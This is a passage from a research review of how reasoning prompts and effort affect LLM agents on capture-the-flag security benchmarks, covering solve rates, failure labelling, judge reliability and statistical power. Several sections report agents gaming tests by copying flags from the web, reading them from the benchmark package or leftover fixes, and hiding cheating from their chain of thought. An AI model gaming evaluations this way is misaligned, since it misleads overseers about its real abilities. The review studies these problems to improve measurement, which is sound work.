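|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.4% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4% | 52.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 48.4% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 48.9% | 47.6% |

These scores give the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model won against the others in the study, counting ties as half, rather than its solve rate. The authors conclude that reasoning has little effect, which is fair for the group as a whole. But Gemini did worse with more reasoning and GPT-5.1 did better, and for each of them the 90% confidence intervals at the two settings don't overlap. Winning a comparison by one run out of five counts as much as winning it by all five, so these shifts could come from small differences in solve rates. The default setting also allowed some reasoning, so the test compared less reasoning with more.

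Almost 98% of the failed runs hit the token limit, and only about 1% ended with three wrong flags. Extra reasoning uses up the tokens that these runs were short of. Honarvar and colleagues don't break these figures down by reasoning setting, and they suggest repeating the test with more tokens.

In one recent test, reasoning didn't help even though turns were scarce, which suggests that the type of limit doesn't explain everything. In *CT0*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) gave two large models five steps for each of Cybench's 171 subtasks. Alias3-max, made by his own company, Alias Robotics, got 96 right without extended thinking and 97 with it. Mistral Large 4 got 93 both times. He describes reasoning as the only difference, though the thinking agents also had about twice the output allowance. One attempt per subtask can't rule out a modest effect, and alias3-max completed 17 full challenges with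 thinking on, up from 13.

Stronger models may gain less from a separate reasoning stage, perhaps because they already reason well enough in their visible responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain of one task would fit that explanation. No study has tested it by switching off both kinds of reasoning in the same CTF agent.

### Reasoning effort on reverse-engineering challenges

Benkraouda and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of three models on a matched subset of the NYU challenges. Opus 4.7 solved fewer challenges as effort increased, falling from 51.7% at low effort to 48.3% at high (its default) and 44.8% at extra-high. Codex and GPT-5 did worse at medium effort than at baseline and beat the baseline only at the highest setting, where Codex solved 34.5%, up from 24.1%, and GPT-5 solved 43.6%, up from 36.4%.

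These differences probably amount to a few challenges. The rates are consistent with totals of 58 challenges each for Opus and Codex and 55 for GPT-5. If so, between the lowest and highest settings, Opus lost four solves, Codex gained six and GPT-5 gained four. The Opus and Codex rates are also consistent with a subset of 29 challenges, in which case Opus lost two solves and Codex gained three.

Each setting was given one attempt per challenge, so chance could produce all three patterns. If three settings were equally good, their scores would still decline steadily one time in six and dip in the middle one time in three.

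Another possibility is that thinking used up Opus's budget. Opus's failed runs usually ended when the money ran out, so longer reasoning would have left it with fewer actions. Codex nearly always gave up before its money ran out, so it had more budget left for reasoning. GPT-5 is harder to explain, because it also often ran out of money but still improved at the highest setting. Repeating the extra-high runs with a larger budget would test this explanation, since budget and effort were raised only in separate tests.

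Evidence from outside security shows that reasoning can take the place of action in some models. In *CLASHarness* (2026), ten models operated computers with a limit of 20 steps. High effort improved five, left four unchanged and cut the success rate of Gemini 3.5 Flash from 13.5% to 3.0%. That model got stuck in repetitive reasoning and reached the step limit in 92% of its failed rounds. Something similar could have happened to Opus, but showing it would require counting Opus's actions at each effort level.

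More effort may also change how an agent uses its time. Sun and colleagues found that agents checked their work more at higher effort, both on tasks they solved and on tasks they failed. Some of this checking was misplaced. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol checked that its output met a numerical condition, but the task's checker rejected the output, although a low-effort run had passed. An agent on a reverse-engineering challenge could similarly use up its budget confirming a wrong theory of the program. Benkraouda and colleagues don't test this explanation or either of the other two.

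### Effort on similar agent tasks

Terminal-Bench, on which agents complete tasks at a command line, is more like CTF work than science questions are. Sun and colleagues ran eight models on its 89 tasks, once per task at each effort setting. The results for five of the models show how much the effect of effort varies.

| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
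| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5% | – | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 56.2% | – | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Inkling | 42.7% | 31.5% | 29.2% | 36.0% | 37.1% |

Luna's gain of more than 31 points is far too large to be luck. Inkling, however, did best with its reasoning off. The smaller changes are less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol solved three fewer tasks at its highest setting than at high effort, because it failed eight that it had solved at high effort and solved five others. Such swaps also appeared in a set of 113 coding tasks with four attempts at each setting, but Sun and colleagues report that they occurred about as often as chance would predict. The researchers therefore call the swaps reversals and don't claim that extra effort made any given task harder.

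Two studies of finding software flaws, a task close to CTF work, reach different conclusions about whether more reasoning effort helps. *SWE-Test* (2026) tests whether an agent can predict an input that triggers a flaw. With feedback, GLM-5.1 succeeded in 15 of 60 trials at low effort, 17 at medium and 23 at high. Without feedback, it succeeded in 4, 2 and 11. The gain with feedback came entirely from fewer constraint failures, which fell from 32 to 23 between low and high effort, while navigation failures rose from 13 to 14. More reasoning apparently helped the model work out what the input had to look like but not where in the code to look. Such help with constraints would be useful on the *Reveree* challenges, where few failed agents had stated the conditions for a correct answer.

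In *RustMizan* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 5 was no better at locating vulnerable lines of code at high effort than at low. The difference was −0.2 points on a measure that combines missed lines with false alarms, with a 95% interval from −6.0 to 5.1, so higher effort could still have a moderate effect in either direction.

Reasoning effort can affect consistency as well as average success. *Claw-Eval* (2026) counts a task as passed only if an agent succeeds in all three of its runs. On 161 general tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 32.3% at a low reasoning budget and 55.9% at a high one, while GPT-5.4 rose only from 57.8% to 60.2%. Gemini also made about twice as many tool calls at the high budget, so its improvement may come as much from extra actions as from better reasoning.

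Sometimes the agent finds the answer through these extra actions. Sun and colleagues found that the containers for one coding benchmark still held the official fix for each task in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, the same as its score at low effort. A solution left in a CTF environment, like the Cybench configuration file that CAISI found, could likewise make an agent that reasons more appear more skilled.

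## Identifying failures from agent transcripts

A solve rate doesn't distinguish an agent that worked out the flag from one that found it in a leftover file, and it gives even less information about failed runs. Researchers therefore use the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote, ran and received. To count different kinds of failure, they have to label each failed run, which they can do in three main ways. The harness can log the event that ended the run. A program can apply fixed rules to the agent's commands, such as flagging any command repeated five times. A person or judge model can also read the transcript and decide what went wrong.

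### How one run can get five labels

Suppose an agent has 20 turns to work on the gardener's password program, which shifts each letter three places and compares the result with a stored text. The agent finds the stored text, "frsshu nhwwoh", and writes that each letter seems to have moved three places. It writes a script to undo the shift, but the script moves the letters forward again and prints "iuvvkx qkzzrk". The agent submits this, and the checker rejects it. After more searching turns up nothing, the agent uses its last five turns to resubmit the same string.

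| Method | Evidence used | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Logged exit reason | Final event | Turn limit |
| Rule about repetition | Last five commands | Stuck repeating itself |
| Rule about flags | Rejected submissions | Wrong flag |
| Reader interested in understanding | Written thought and script | Recognised the cipher, reversed the direction |
| Reader interested in conduct | Script output and later turns | Ignored an obviously bad result |

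All five labels are accurate. The first three would also apply if the agent had completely misunderstood the program. The last two are explanations, but careful readers could disagree about which matters more. Even the exit reason depends on the test's settings, because with a low enough spending cap the log would show a spent budget instead.

### Published sets of labels

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, classified the failures of an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, run in the harness published with NYU CTF Bench. The harness recorded whether a run had reached its turn limit or filled the model's context window. Rules then identified three more specific failures: "format mismatch", where the harness couldn't parse the agent's output; "wrong flag", where the agent failed while submitting flags; and "tunnel vision", where the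 agent issued the same command throughout its final five interactions.

These labels changed a lot when the researchers changed the turn limit. The table gives each label's share of the failures on the 200 NYU challenges.

| Label | 10 turns | 20 turns | 30 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn limit, no more specific label | 67% | 55% | 38% |
| Format mismatch | 7% | 21% | 31% |
| Tunnel vision | 17% | 17% | 11% |
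| Context window exceeded | 7% | 4% | 16% |
| Wrong flag | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Average number of failed challenges | 194.9 | 193.5 | 193.2 |

Tripling the turn limit increased the number of challenges solved by fewer than two on average, but format mismatches rose from about 14 to 60. Wei and colleagues suggest that longer contexts overwhelm the agent and make it forget the required format. The turn limit can also affect the tunnel vision label, because the rule for it covers only the end of a run. An agent that repeats a command from turn 6 to turn 12 and then tries something else would get the label with a limit of 10 turns but not with a limit of 30. A prompt that makes an agent work faster or slower could change the labels in a similar way.

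The repetition rule can catch things that a reader might miss. In one published transcript, the agent repeated almost the same paragraph from turn 5 until it reached the 60-turn limit. In that paragraph, the agent says it plans to examine some output by hand, which would seem reasonable to anyone who read it only once. But the rule can't be used to tell why the agent got stuck.

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) classified failures only by how the logs showed each attempt ended. They ran three models in two harnesses, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, on NYU CTF Bench, with a cap of about $3 per attempt. Of 2,866 failed attempts, 45% reached the cost limit, 30% stalled and 24% ended when the agent gave up. They call an attempt "suspended" when it stalls because a command never finishes, such as a script with an endless loop.

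Lee and colleagues attribute these stalls to the execution environment rather than to the agent's reasoning, but a person reading the transcripts might well blame the agent's plan for some of the stalls they describe. In cryptography challenges, agents wrote searches with no stopping point. In other challenges, an agent's script waited for a reply that the target program would never send.

How failed runs ended depended heavily on the harness, even with the same models and challenges. With EnIGMA, 58% of failures reached the cost limit and 21% stalled, compared with 34% and 39% with D-CIPHER. The D-CIPHER figures don't generalize to other studies. In *Reveree*, which also used D-CIPHER, tool errors and timeouts together caused only 6% of failures, although the models and mix of challenges were different.

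Explaining why an agent failed requires reading its transcript. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2025) presents CTFJudge, which does this with three language-model agents. One summarises an expert's written solution as a list of steps, and another does the same for the tested agent's transcript. The third compares the two summaries and scores the tested agent on six skills, such as reconnaissance and adaptability. If the tested agent failed, the third also chooses one or more reasons from 21 categories.

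The researchers tried seven models on 50 challenges, and 207 of the 350 runs failed. CTFJudge most often attributed these failures to gaps in knowledge or domain expertise, followed by failure to develop an exploit (a working attack on the flaw) and insufficient reconnaissance. It seldom attributed them to the environment. This contrasts with the many stalls in *CTFusion*, but a judge could classify a stalled script as a failure to develop an exploit.

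Shao and colleagues also report that weaker models accumulated more failure labels, and they treat Claude 4 Sonnet's low counts as a sign of robustness. But Claude failed 12 challenges, while Llama 4 Maverick failed 46. Llama would have nearly four times as many labels even if the two models failed in the same ways. Showing that they fail differently would require dividing each count by the model's number of failures.

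*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) examines agents' transcripts from 17 new challenges written for a live university event. The paper attributes most failures to unproductive loops or to limits of the tools and environment, but gives no counts. Some agents running on Claude Haiku 3.5, for instance, reread the instructions and started over, losing their progress.

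| Study | Source of the label | Labels per failure | Leading labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, 20 turns, NYU challenges | Log and fixed rules | One | Turn limit, format mismatch, tunnel vision |
| Shao and colleagues | Judge model reading summaries | One or more | Knowledge gap, exploit development, reconnaissance |
| Lee and colleagues | Log | One | Cost limit, stall, giving up |
| Tang and colleagues | Researchers' reading | Not specified | Loops, tool and environment limits |

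Percentages from these studies should not be compared or added together. Giving up accounts for 24% of failures in *CTFusion*, but it doesn't appear in the results of Wei and colleagues, who had removed the command for giving up. The categories also overlap. The gardener's agent could count under "turn limit" in one study, "tunnel vision" in another and "knowledge gap" in a third. CTFJudge can give a failure several labels, so its shares could total more than 100%. *CTFusion* counts attempts, up to three per challenge, which gives extra weight to challenges that agents never solve.

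### How well judges agree with people

Benkraouda and colleagues compared *Reveree*'s labels with a person's. One author, who has eight years of experience in reverse engineering, read 15 runs and decided which of the eight stages each agent had reached. Benkraouda and colleagues report that 113 of these 120 decisions (94%) matched the published labels.

That figure overstates the judge model's accuracy, because half the decisions concerned stages that fixed rules usually detect. The labels for those stages matched the annotator's every time. The judge matched the annotator in 53 of 60 decisions, or 88%, on the four stages that require understanding. Agreement was lowest, at 12 of 15, on whether the agent had stated the conditions that a correct answer must meet. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for that stage extends from 55% to 93%.

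In six of the seven disagreements, the judge withheld credit that the annotator gave. Four of the seven came from a single solved run, in which the annotator gave credit for understanding at every stage and the judge gave none. The judge therefore seems cautious about giving credit, and *Reveree* may understate how much its agents understood. Errors can cluster in one run, so the 60 decisions provide less evidence than 60 independent ones would, and the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval of 78% to 94%.

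Some agreement would also occur by chance. Two readers who each credited 70% of the stages at random would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Researchers often report a statistic that corrects for this, but the *Reveree* figures are raw agreement rates.

The conclusion that agents fail hard challenges for lack of comprehension depends on failed runs from the NYU challenges, but the sample of 15 runs includes only four of these. The list of sampled runs gives the model, challenge and outcome but not the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the judge is equally accurate for agents that write a lot and agents that write little. The annotator also read the same material as the judge, so a fluent but empty passage could have persuaded them both.

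The 2025 paper gives no figure for CTFJudge's agreement with people. Shao and colleagues set the judge to a low temperature so that it would grade consistently, but a consistent judge can repeat the same mistake. In Tang and colleagues' study, one expert coded players' chats with an AI assistant. The researchers similarly write that checking these codes against the same expert's earlier ones measured consistency, not correctness.

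The outcome of a run may also influence CTFJudge's scores. *Reveree*'s judge works without the outcome, but CTFJudge's instructions include explaining why the agent failed, if it did, so CTFJudge must either be given the outcome or infer it. It gave successful runs higher scores for method, efficiency and adaptability. Those runs may have been better, or CTFJudge may have scored their approach higher because the run succeeded.

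Three published examples suggest that its six scores aren't very independent and may reflect one overall impression. One agent got 1.0 for every skill, another got 0.75 for every skill, and the third got zero for every skill. These examples are illustrations and may not be typical.

Still, reading a transcript can reveal things that a log does not record. In the run that scored 0.75, DeepSeek V3 correctly turned a file of numbers into a QR code, failed to scan it with two different programs and gave up. A log would show only that the agent quit, but CTFJudge identified that the approach was sound and that the environment had prevented the last step.

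An intervention can test such an explanation. Tang and colleagues describe an agent that used up its budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine with no display. When its developers tried the challenge again, a person steered the agent towards reading the code, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and suggested a broader search, and the agent solved it. The environment was evidently part of the problem, but the person also gave hints about the analysis, so the missing display may not have been the only cause.

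### The effect of longer transcripts on labels

Labelling failures by reading transcripts also makes it harder to compare prompts. A prompt that asks for reasoning produces more text, which gives the reader more chances to find a false statement, a plan or a sign of understanding. A label could therefore become more common even if the behaviour it is supposed to measure hasn't changed. This is an inference from how the labels work, as none of these studies measured the effect directly.

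Longer runs can get the hallucination label more often even when the agent is no less accurate. Suppose a judge applies the label to any run with at least one false statement, and each statement has an independent 2% chance of being false. A run with 10 statements would get the label 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and a run with 40 would get it 55% of the time (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). Counting false statements per hundred statements would remove this distortion.

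Extra text could also change which explanation a judge chooses. If the gardener's agent returned only commands and ran out of turns before writing its script, the transcript would not show that the agent had recognised the cipher, and a judge might call the failure a knowledge gap. If the agent had also written one sentence about shifted letters, the judge might call it a failure to build the solution. Across many runs, the reasoning prompt would appear to improve the agent's knowledge, although it had only made that knowledge visible.

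*Reveree* partly protects against this. Its rules check the commands that the agent ran, so an agent can't get credit for building a solver by mentioning one in a plan. The judge must cite evidence for any understanding it credits to the agent, and that evidence can come from the commands and their output as well as from the written reasoning. These safeguards make empty claims less likely to succeed, but they can't recover an insight that the agent never wrote down and that its commands don't reveal.

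The study's results suggest that agents don't automatically get credit for writing more text. The table shows the average share of stages reached by the four models tested with every prompt.

| Challenges | Vanilla | Ledger | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| picoCTF | 66% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| NYU | 55% | 54% | 62% | 60% |

None of the three added prompts beat vanilla on picoCTF, as they should have if more writing always raised the score. The rise under ReAct and Reflexion on the NYU challenges could therefore reflect real progress. Extra writing could still distort the score modestly, because the judge decides only about half the stages and even the vanilla agents wrote some reasoning. The joint exercise's hallucination labels did not increase consistently either, although its label for keeping to the task partly depended on words such as "step".

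Researchers could separate the written reasoning's effect on the labels from its effect on the agent's actions by labelling the same finished runs twice, once in full and once with the reasoning removed. Any change in the labels would come from the text, because the agent's actions would be identical. If the labels for two prompts still differed after the reasoning was removed, the agents must have acted differently. Researchers could also run the reverse test by having another model add plausible thoughts before each command in action-only runs, then checking whether the judge rated the agent's understanding higher.

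Neither test measures understanding, because removing the text also removes real evidence of it. To measure understanding, testers could stop agents at the same point under each prompt and ask a question with a checkable answer, such as how many places the gardener's program shifts each letter. The reply would carry the same weight however much the agent had written before.

### Whether written reasoning explains the action

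A reader who understands a transcript perfectly could still mislabel a failure if the agent's stated reasons didn't lead to its actions. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" when it reflects what produced the model's answer. Most of the direct evidence on faithfulness comes from question answering.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic inserted hints into questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it.

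These models are older than many of the agents in recent CTF studies, and a multiple-choice question is very different from a run of 30 commands. The thoughts in a CTF agent's memory may also affect its later commands, even when they leave something out. But an agent can be influenced by things it doesn't mention. Opus 4.7 reproduced the exact flag for 7% of *Reveree*'s picoCTF challenges when given only their descriptions, without files or tools. During an ordinary run, it could write a plausible analysis and then submit a flag it already knew.

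A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see what the agent does next. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this with question answering in 2023, cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The answers changed often on some tasks and rarely on others. In the gardener's challenge, a tester could pause the agent after it writes that each letter has moved three places, change "three" to "two" and let it continue. If the agent's script still moves the letters by three, the written thought probably didn't determine the action. If the script moves them by two, the thought mattered, although the agent might have had other reasons it never wrote down.

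## What prompt comparisons can establish about reliability

An agent is capable of a task if it can solve the task at all, and reliable if it does so consistently, both under identical conditions and when a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a file name, changes. Most comparisons of reasoning prompts report an average solve rate, which mixes capability with reliability, so a prompt can raise that average while making the agent less reliable.

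### Why an average hides reliability

If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task on each independent run, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five runs (1 − 0.5⁵) and a 3% chance of solving it all five times (0.5⁵). The chance of at least one success matters to someone assessing a threat, because an attacker may be able to try repeatedly, while anyone who has to depend on the agent needs to know the chance that it succeeds every time.

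| Chance of success on each run | Average solve rate | Tasks solved at least once in five runs | Tasks solved in all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% on half the tasks, 20% on the rest | 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 50% on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 60% on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% |

The first three agents all have a solve rate of 50%, although one always solves the same half of the tasks and another solves each task half the time. If a new prompt turned the first agent into the last, the solve rate would rise from 50% to 60%, but the share of tasks that the agent could be trusted to solve would fall from 50% to 8%.

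In tests by Turtayev and colleagues, ten attempts raised GPT-4o's total from 26 to 43 of 85 tasks. An agent that always solved the same tasks would have stayed at 26, and one with an equal chance on every task would have reached about 83. Real agents fall between these extremes. GPT-4o seems to have had many tasks it could never solve and a smaller group it solved only sometimes.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger set of runs. They ran 22 models once on each of 23 Cybench tasks under each of three prompts, which differed in how strictly they forbade cheating. Where no cheating occurred, a model's result on a task changed between prompts 18.9% of the time. If each model had kept its score but had the same chance of solving every task, its results would have changed about twice as often. The prompts may have caused some of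 the changes, so 18.9% is only a rough measure of chance variation. From this rate, Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of one model can differ by about four of the 23 tasks by chance.

Repeated runs are the best way to establish reliability, if there are enough of them. On ExploitBench, a test built around a browser's JavaScript engine, Anthropic ran three trials with each of two prompt variants. One variant added messages that told the agent to wrap up when it neared its turn limit or to continue if it stopped early. Three trials can show that an agent is erratic but not that it is dependable, because an agent with a 50% chance of success in each trial would succeed in all three one time in eight.

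Exact repeats also address only half of the definition of reliability. To learn whether an agent copes with small changes, testers need altered versions of each task, such as the rewritten source code that Honarvar and colleagues used.

### Testing a gain of seven challenges

The largest gain from a reasoning prompt in *Reveree* came when GPT-5.4 used ReAct on the NYU challenges. Benkraouda and colleagues published solve rates consistent with 20 of 59 challenges solved with the vanilla prompt and 27 with ReAct.

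Because the model tried the same challenges with both prompts, a fair test compares the results challenge by challenge. Challenges with the same result under both prompts favour neither, so the test leaves them out. If the prompts were equally good, each remaining challenge would be equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed, in either direction. For seven challenges gained and none lost, it is 2 × 0.5⁷, or about 0.016.

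A net gain of seven can also come from many other splits, and Benkraouda and colleagues don't report which one occurred.

| Challenges gained with ReAct | Challenges lost | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.14 |

ReAct's gain over vanilla is significant at the usual 0.05 level only if ReAct failed no more than one of the challenges that vanilla solved. If results changed as often as in the tests by Kouremetis and colleagues, about 11 of the 59 would differ. ReAct would then have solved nine challenges that vanilla failed and failed two that vanilla solved, so the gain would not be significant.

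This was also the largest of twelve differences, one for each pairing of four models with three added prompts on these challenges. A strict correction for multiple comparisons multiplies the p-value by twelve, which would raise even the most favourable value from 0.016 to 0.19.

The evidence for ReAct is stronger when the four models are pooled. In about 230 pairs of runs, they solved 17 more NYU challenges with ReAct than with vanilla. If 19% of the pairs had different outcomes, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. Adjusting for the fact that ReAct was the best of three added prompts raises that figure to about 5%. ReAct probably helped on these challenges in this harness, but the evidence for any single model is weak.

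To settle such questions, testers would need many more runs. Suppose the true solve rates under two prompts are 35% and 45%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 level, the number of independent runs needed with each prompt is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.10² ≈ 370

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 significance threshold and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket measures the variation between runs, and the denominator is the square of the difference.

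Testing both prompts on the same tasks greatly reduces the number of tasks needed. If a fifth of tasks came out differently under the two prompts, about 155 tasks would be enough, with one run of each task per prompt. That is still nearly four times the 40 tasks in Cybench, and repeating those 40 would not make up for the missing tasks.

When testers try several prompts and report the best score, luck tends to inflate the result. If four equally good prompts were each run once on 59 challenges, with the same run-to-run variation as before, the best would score on average about four points above their shared true rate and eight points above the worst. Testers can avoid this by choosing a prompt on one set of challenges and measuring it on another. Turtayev and colleagues chose their final agent on the same 85 tasks they used for its score. Kouremetis and colleagues also drafted several prompts,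 but chose two based on their wording rather than their results.

### Flags from memory

A model that remembers a flag from its training data can solve the challenge without understanding it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* describes an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro that could not download the program it was supposed to examine, wrote that the challenge was well known, and then produced the correct flag. A model that remembers a flag would usually produce it under any prompt, which narrows the difference between prompts. But a prompt that asks for written thoughts gives the model more opportunity to recall a flag, so it could raise the score without improving the agent's analysis. No study of reasoning prompts has measured this effect.

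Opus 4.7 sometimes reproduced exact picoCTF flags from the challenge descriptions alone. Benkraouda and colleagues also counted partial matches of at least four consecutive characters. On picoCTF, Opus and GPT-5 each had partial matches in 26% of cases and Codex in 19%, though GPT-5 and Codex produced no exact flags. On the NYU challenges, no model produced an exact flag, and partial matches never exceeded 3.3%. Some partial matches may be guesses, because a flag often spells out a phrase about its challenge and a match needs only four characters.

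Guessing also makes it harder to interpret the check in which Turtayev and colleagues' agent got nine flags right without doing the work. Seven came within two turns, which the team took as a sign that those tasks were easy. In ordinary testing, while working on task 16, the agent used a web address from task 54 and found that task's flag there, which suggests that it had seen part of the benchmark in training.

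Another way to test for memorization is to change a challenge's superficial details and see whether the agent still solves it. Benkraouda and colleagues reran the challenges each model had solved, with a new name or a paraphrased description. No model lost more than 5% of its solves on picoCTF, but the losses were larger on the NYU challenges.

| Model | NYU solves lost after renaming | NYU solves lost after paraphrasing |
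|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8% | 8% |
| Codex | 19% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 25% |

Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that agents rely on surface cues, but an identical second run would also have lost some solves. If 19% of results change between runs, about half of those, or 9.5% of all challenges, go from success to failure. GPT-5 had solved 39% of the NYU challenges, so it would lose about a quarter of its solves (9.5 / 39) by chance, which is close to what it did lose. Chance would also explain why the losses were larger on the NYU challenges, where the models recalled almost nothing, than on the easier picoCTF challenges. To separate chance from the effect of the new names, the researchers would also have to rerun the original challenges.

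Lee and colleagues tried to suppress memory by telling agents in the prompt not to use pre-trained knowledge about the assignment and to "rely only on your own reasoning". With three attempts at each of 180 challenges, GPT-4.1 fell from 26 solves to 17 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 23 to 18. The combined total fell from 49 to 35 out of 360.

Lee and colleagues attribute much of the agents' original success to recalled or reconstructed solutions. They may be right, but the instruction could also have discouraged the use of legitimate knowledge, because a model can't neatly separate a remembered solution from the general technique. It might also have made the agents hesitate to submit an answer. Chance is another possible explanation, since a gap this large would arise by luck about one time in ten if the two sets of results were independent. A challenge-by-challenge comparison would probably be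 more decisive, but the paper doesn't give one. Someone who knew only the wording and the scores might conclude that asking for reasoning does harm.

New challenges offer much better protection against contamination. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live contests, where no solutions existed yet. The agents solved 6.3% of the challenges, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. The live challenges may have been harder, so the gap doesn't measure contamination. Comparing prompts on the same new challenges would avoid this problem.

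Lee and colleagues counted 192 online contests between January and August 2025, so testers have many to choose from. Their software enters all the agents as one team, keeps each agent's progress separate and forwards only the first correct flag to the organisers, so testers can repeat attempts without distorting the scoreboard. The challenges are new only until players publish their solutions. After that, testers have to block internet access and use models trained before the contest.

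### Flags from shortcuts

An agent with internet access can also look up a flag it doesn't remember. When Lee and colleagues added web search to an agent, its solve rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. They found 71 cheating attempts in its logs, 63 of which involved copying a flag. One agent installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag from it.

Kouremetis and colleagues show how much a prompt can affect whether agents with web tools cheat. They compared three prompts: a baseline with no rule against cheating, a standard version with a request for a legitimate solution, and a severe version with a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure. They then examined the transcripts using a judge model, a pattern-matching program and a human reviewer.

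| Prompt | Runs with a cheating attempt | Runs with a correct flag | Correct flag and no cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

The standard row leaves out Grok 4.20, which ended most of its runs without acting. Compared with the baseline prompt, the severe prompt appears to make agents worse if every correct flag counts, but better if only clean solves count.

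Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, argue that a score supports a claim about a capability only if an agent needs that capability to earn the score. They define a gap, G, as the score obtained through a shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. Their 15 benchmarks don't include a CTF collection, but the idea extends easily to a comparison of prompts A and B. If S is the reported score and I is the score without shortcuts, then

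S_B − S_A = (I_B − I_A) + (G_B − G_A)

The reported difference between two prompts equals the true difference only if shortcuts inflate both scores equally. Between the baseline and the severe prompt, clean solves, used here as a proxy for true success, rose by 8.3 percentage points, but shortcut solves fell by 13.2, so the reported score fell by 4.9. A reasoning prompt that made agents search more thoroughly could also change the number of shortcut solves.

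Clean solves can understate an agent's ability, because a run counts as cheated if the agent searched for a solution, even if it could have solved the task without one. Opus 4.8 found 19 flags under the baseline prompt, only 8 of them cleanly, and 20 under the standard prompt, all cleanly. It could evidently solve most of these tasks without searching for solutions. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the rule redirected effort towards real problem-solving. That may have happened, but part of the rise in clean solves must come from agents skipping searches they didn't need.

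Blocking web access would not remove every shortcut. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* traces 1,056 flags that six models recovered from 240 challenges. In 72.9% of cases, the agent had carried out an attack first. In another 10.9%, it had worked out the flag in its written reasoning, and a person confirmed the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support, and on Cybench this share was 31.0%. Most of the unsupported flags (151) were exposed in the challenge environment, while only 17 came from recall or outside lookup.

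Counting only flags backed by an executed attack lowered the six models' scores by 17% to 23% and changed their ranking. If a reasoning prompt led agents to work through problems in writing instead of running scripts, their scores under this rule could fall even if their understanding stayed the same. For example, an agent that decodes the gardener's password without running a script has understood the cipher but would lose credit.

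Estimates of how common cheating is vary widely. CAISI found that agents had solved Cybench tasks by looking up answers in at least 0.3% of its logs. Kouremetis and colleagues reported cheating in 15% of their baseline runs, but they included runs in which the agent searched for a solution and may not have needed it. Their agents also had dedicated search tools and no rule against using them.

An agent's written reasoning is not a dependable way to catch cheating. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating tried it, often without mentioning it in its chain of thought. Simple searches of the agent's commands don't work well either. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* tests a keyword detector that flagged 28% of the properly supported solves and 29% of the unsupported ones. The best protection is to remove answers and internet access from the test environment,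 then audit the transcripts from every prompt by the same rules.

### Scores near the ceiling

Suppose a prompt multiplies the odds of success on every task by 1.5. An agent's chance of solving each task would rise from 40% to 50%, a gain of four tasks out of Cybench's 40. If the agent started at 95%, its chance would rise to 96.6%, a gain of less than one task. The prompt has the same effect on the odds in both cases, but only the first gain is likely to be noticed.

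The strongest models reached the maximum score on Cybench in 2026. Anthropic reports in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model solved all 35 tasks it tried in all ten trials. Its separate reasoning stage was turned off, but it could write out thoughts through a tool. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about frontier models. A new prompt could make such a model cheaper, faster or worse at these tasks, but it couldn't raise the score.

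This result is also unusually good evidence of reliability. With 350 successes and no failures, the failure rate on the same tasks in the same harness is probably below 1%. The evidence for any one task is weaker, because an agent with a 74% chance of success would succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Since the trials repeated the same conditions, they also don't show how the model performs under different conditions.

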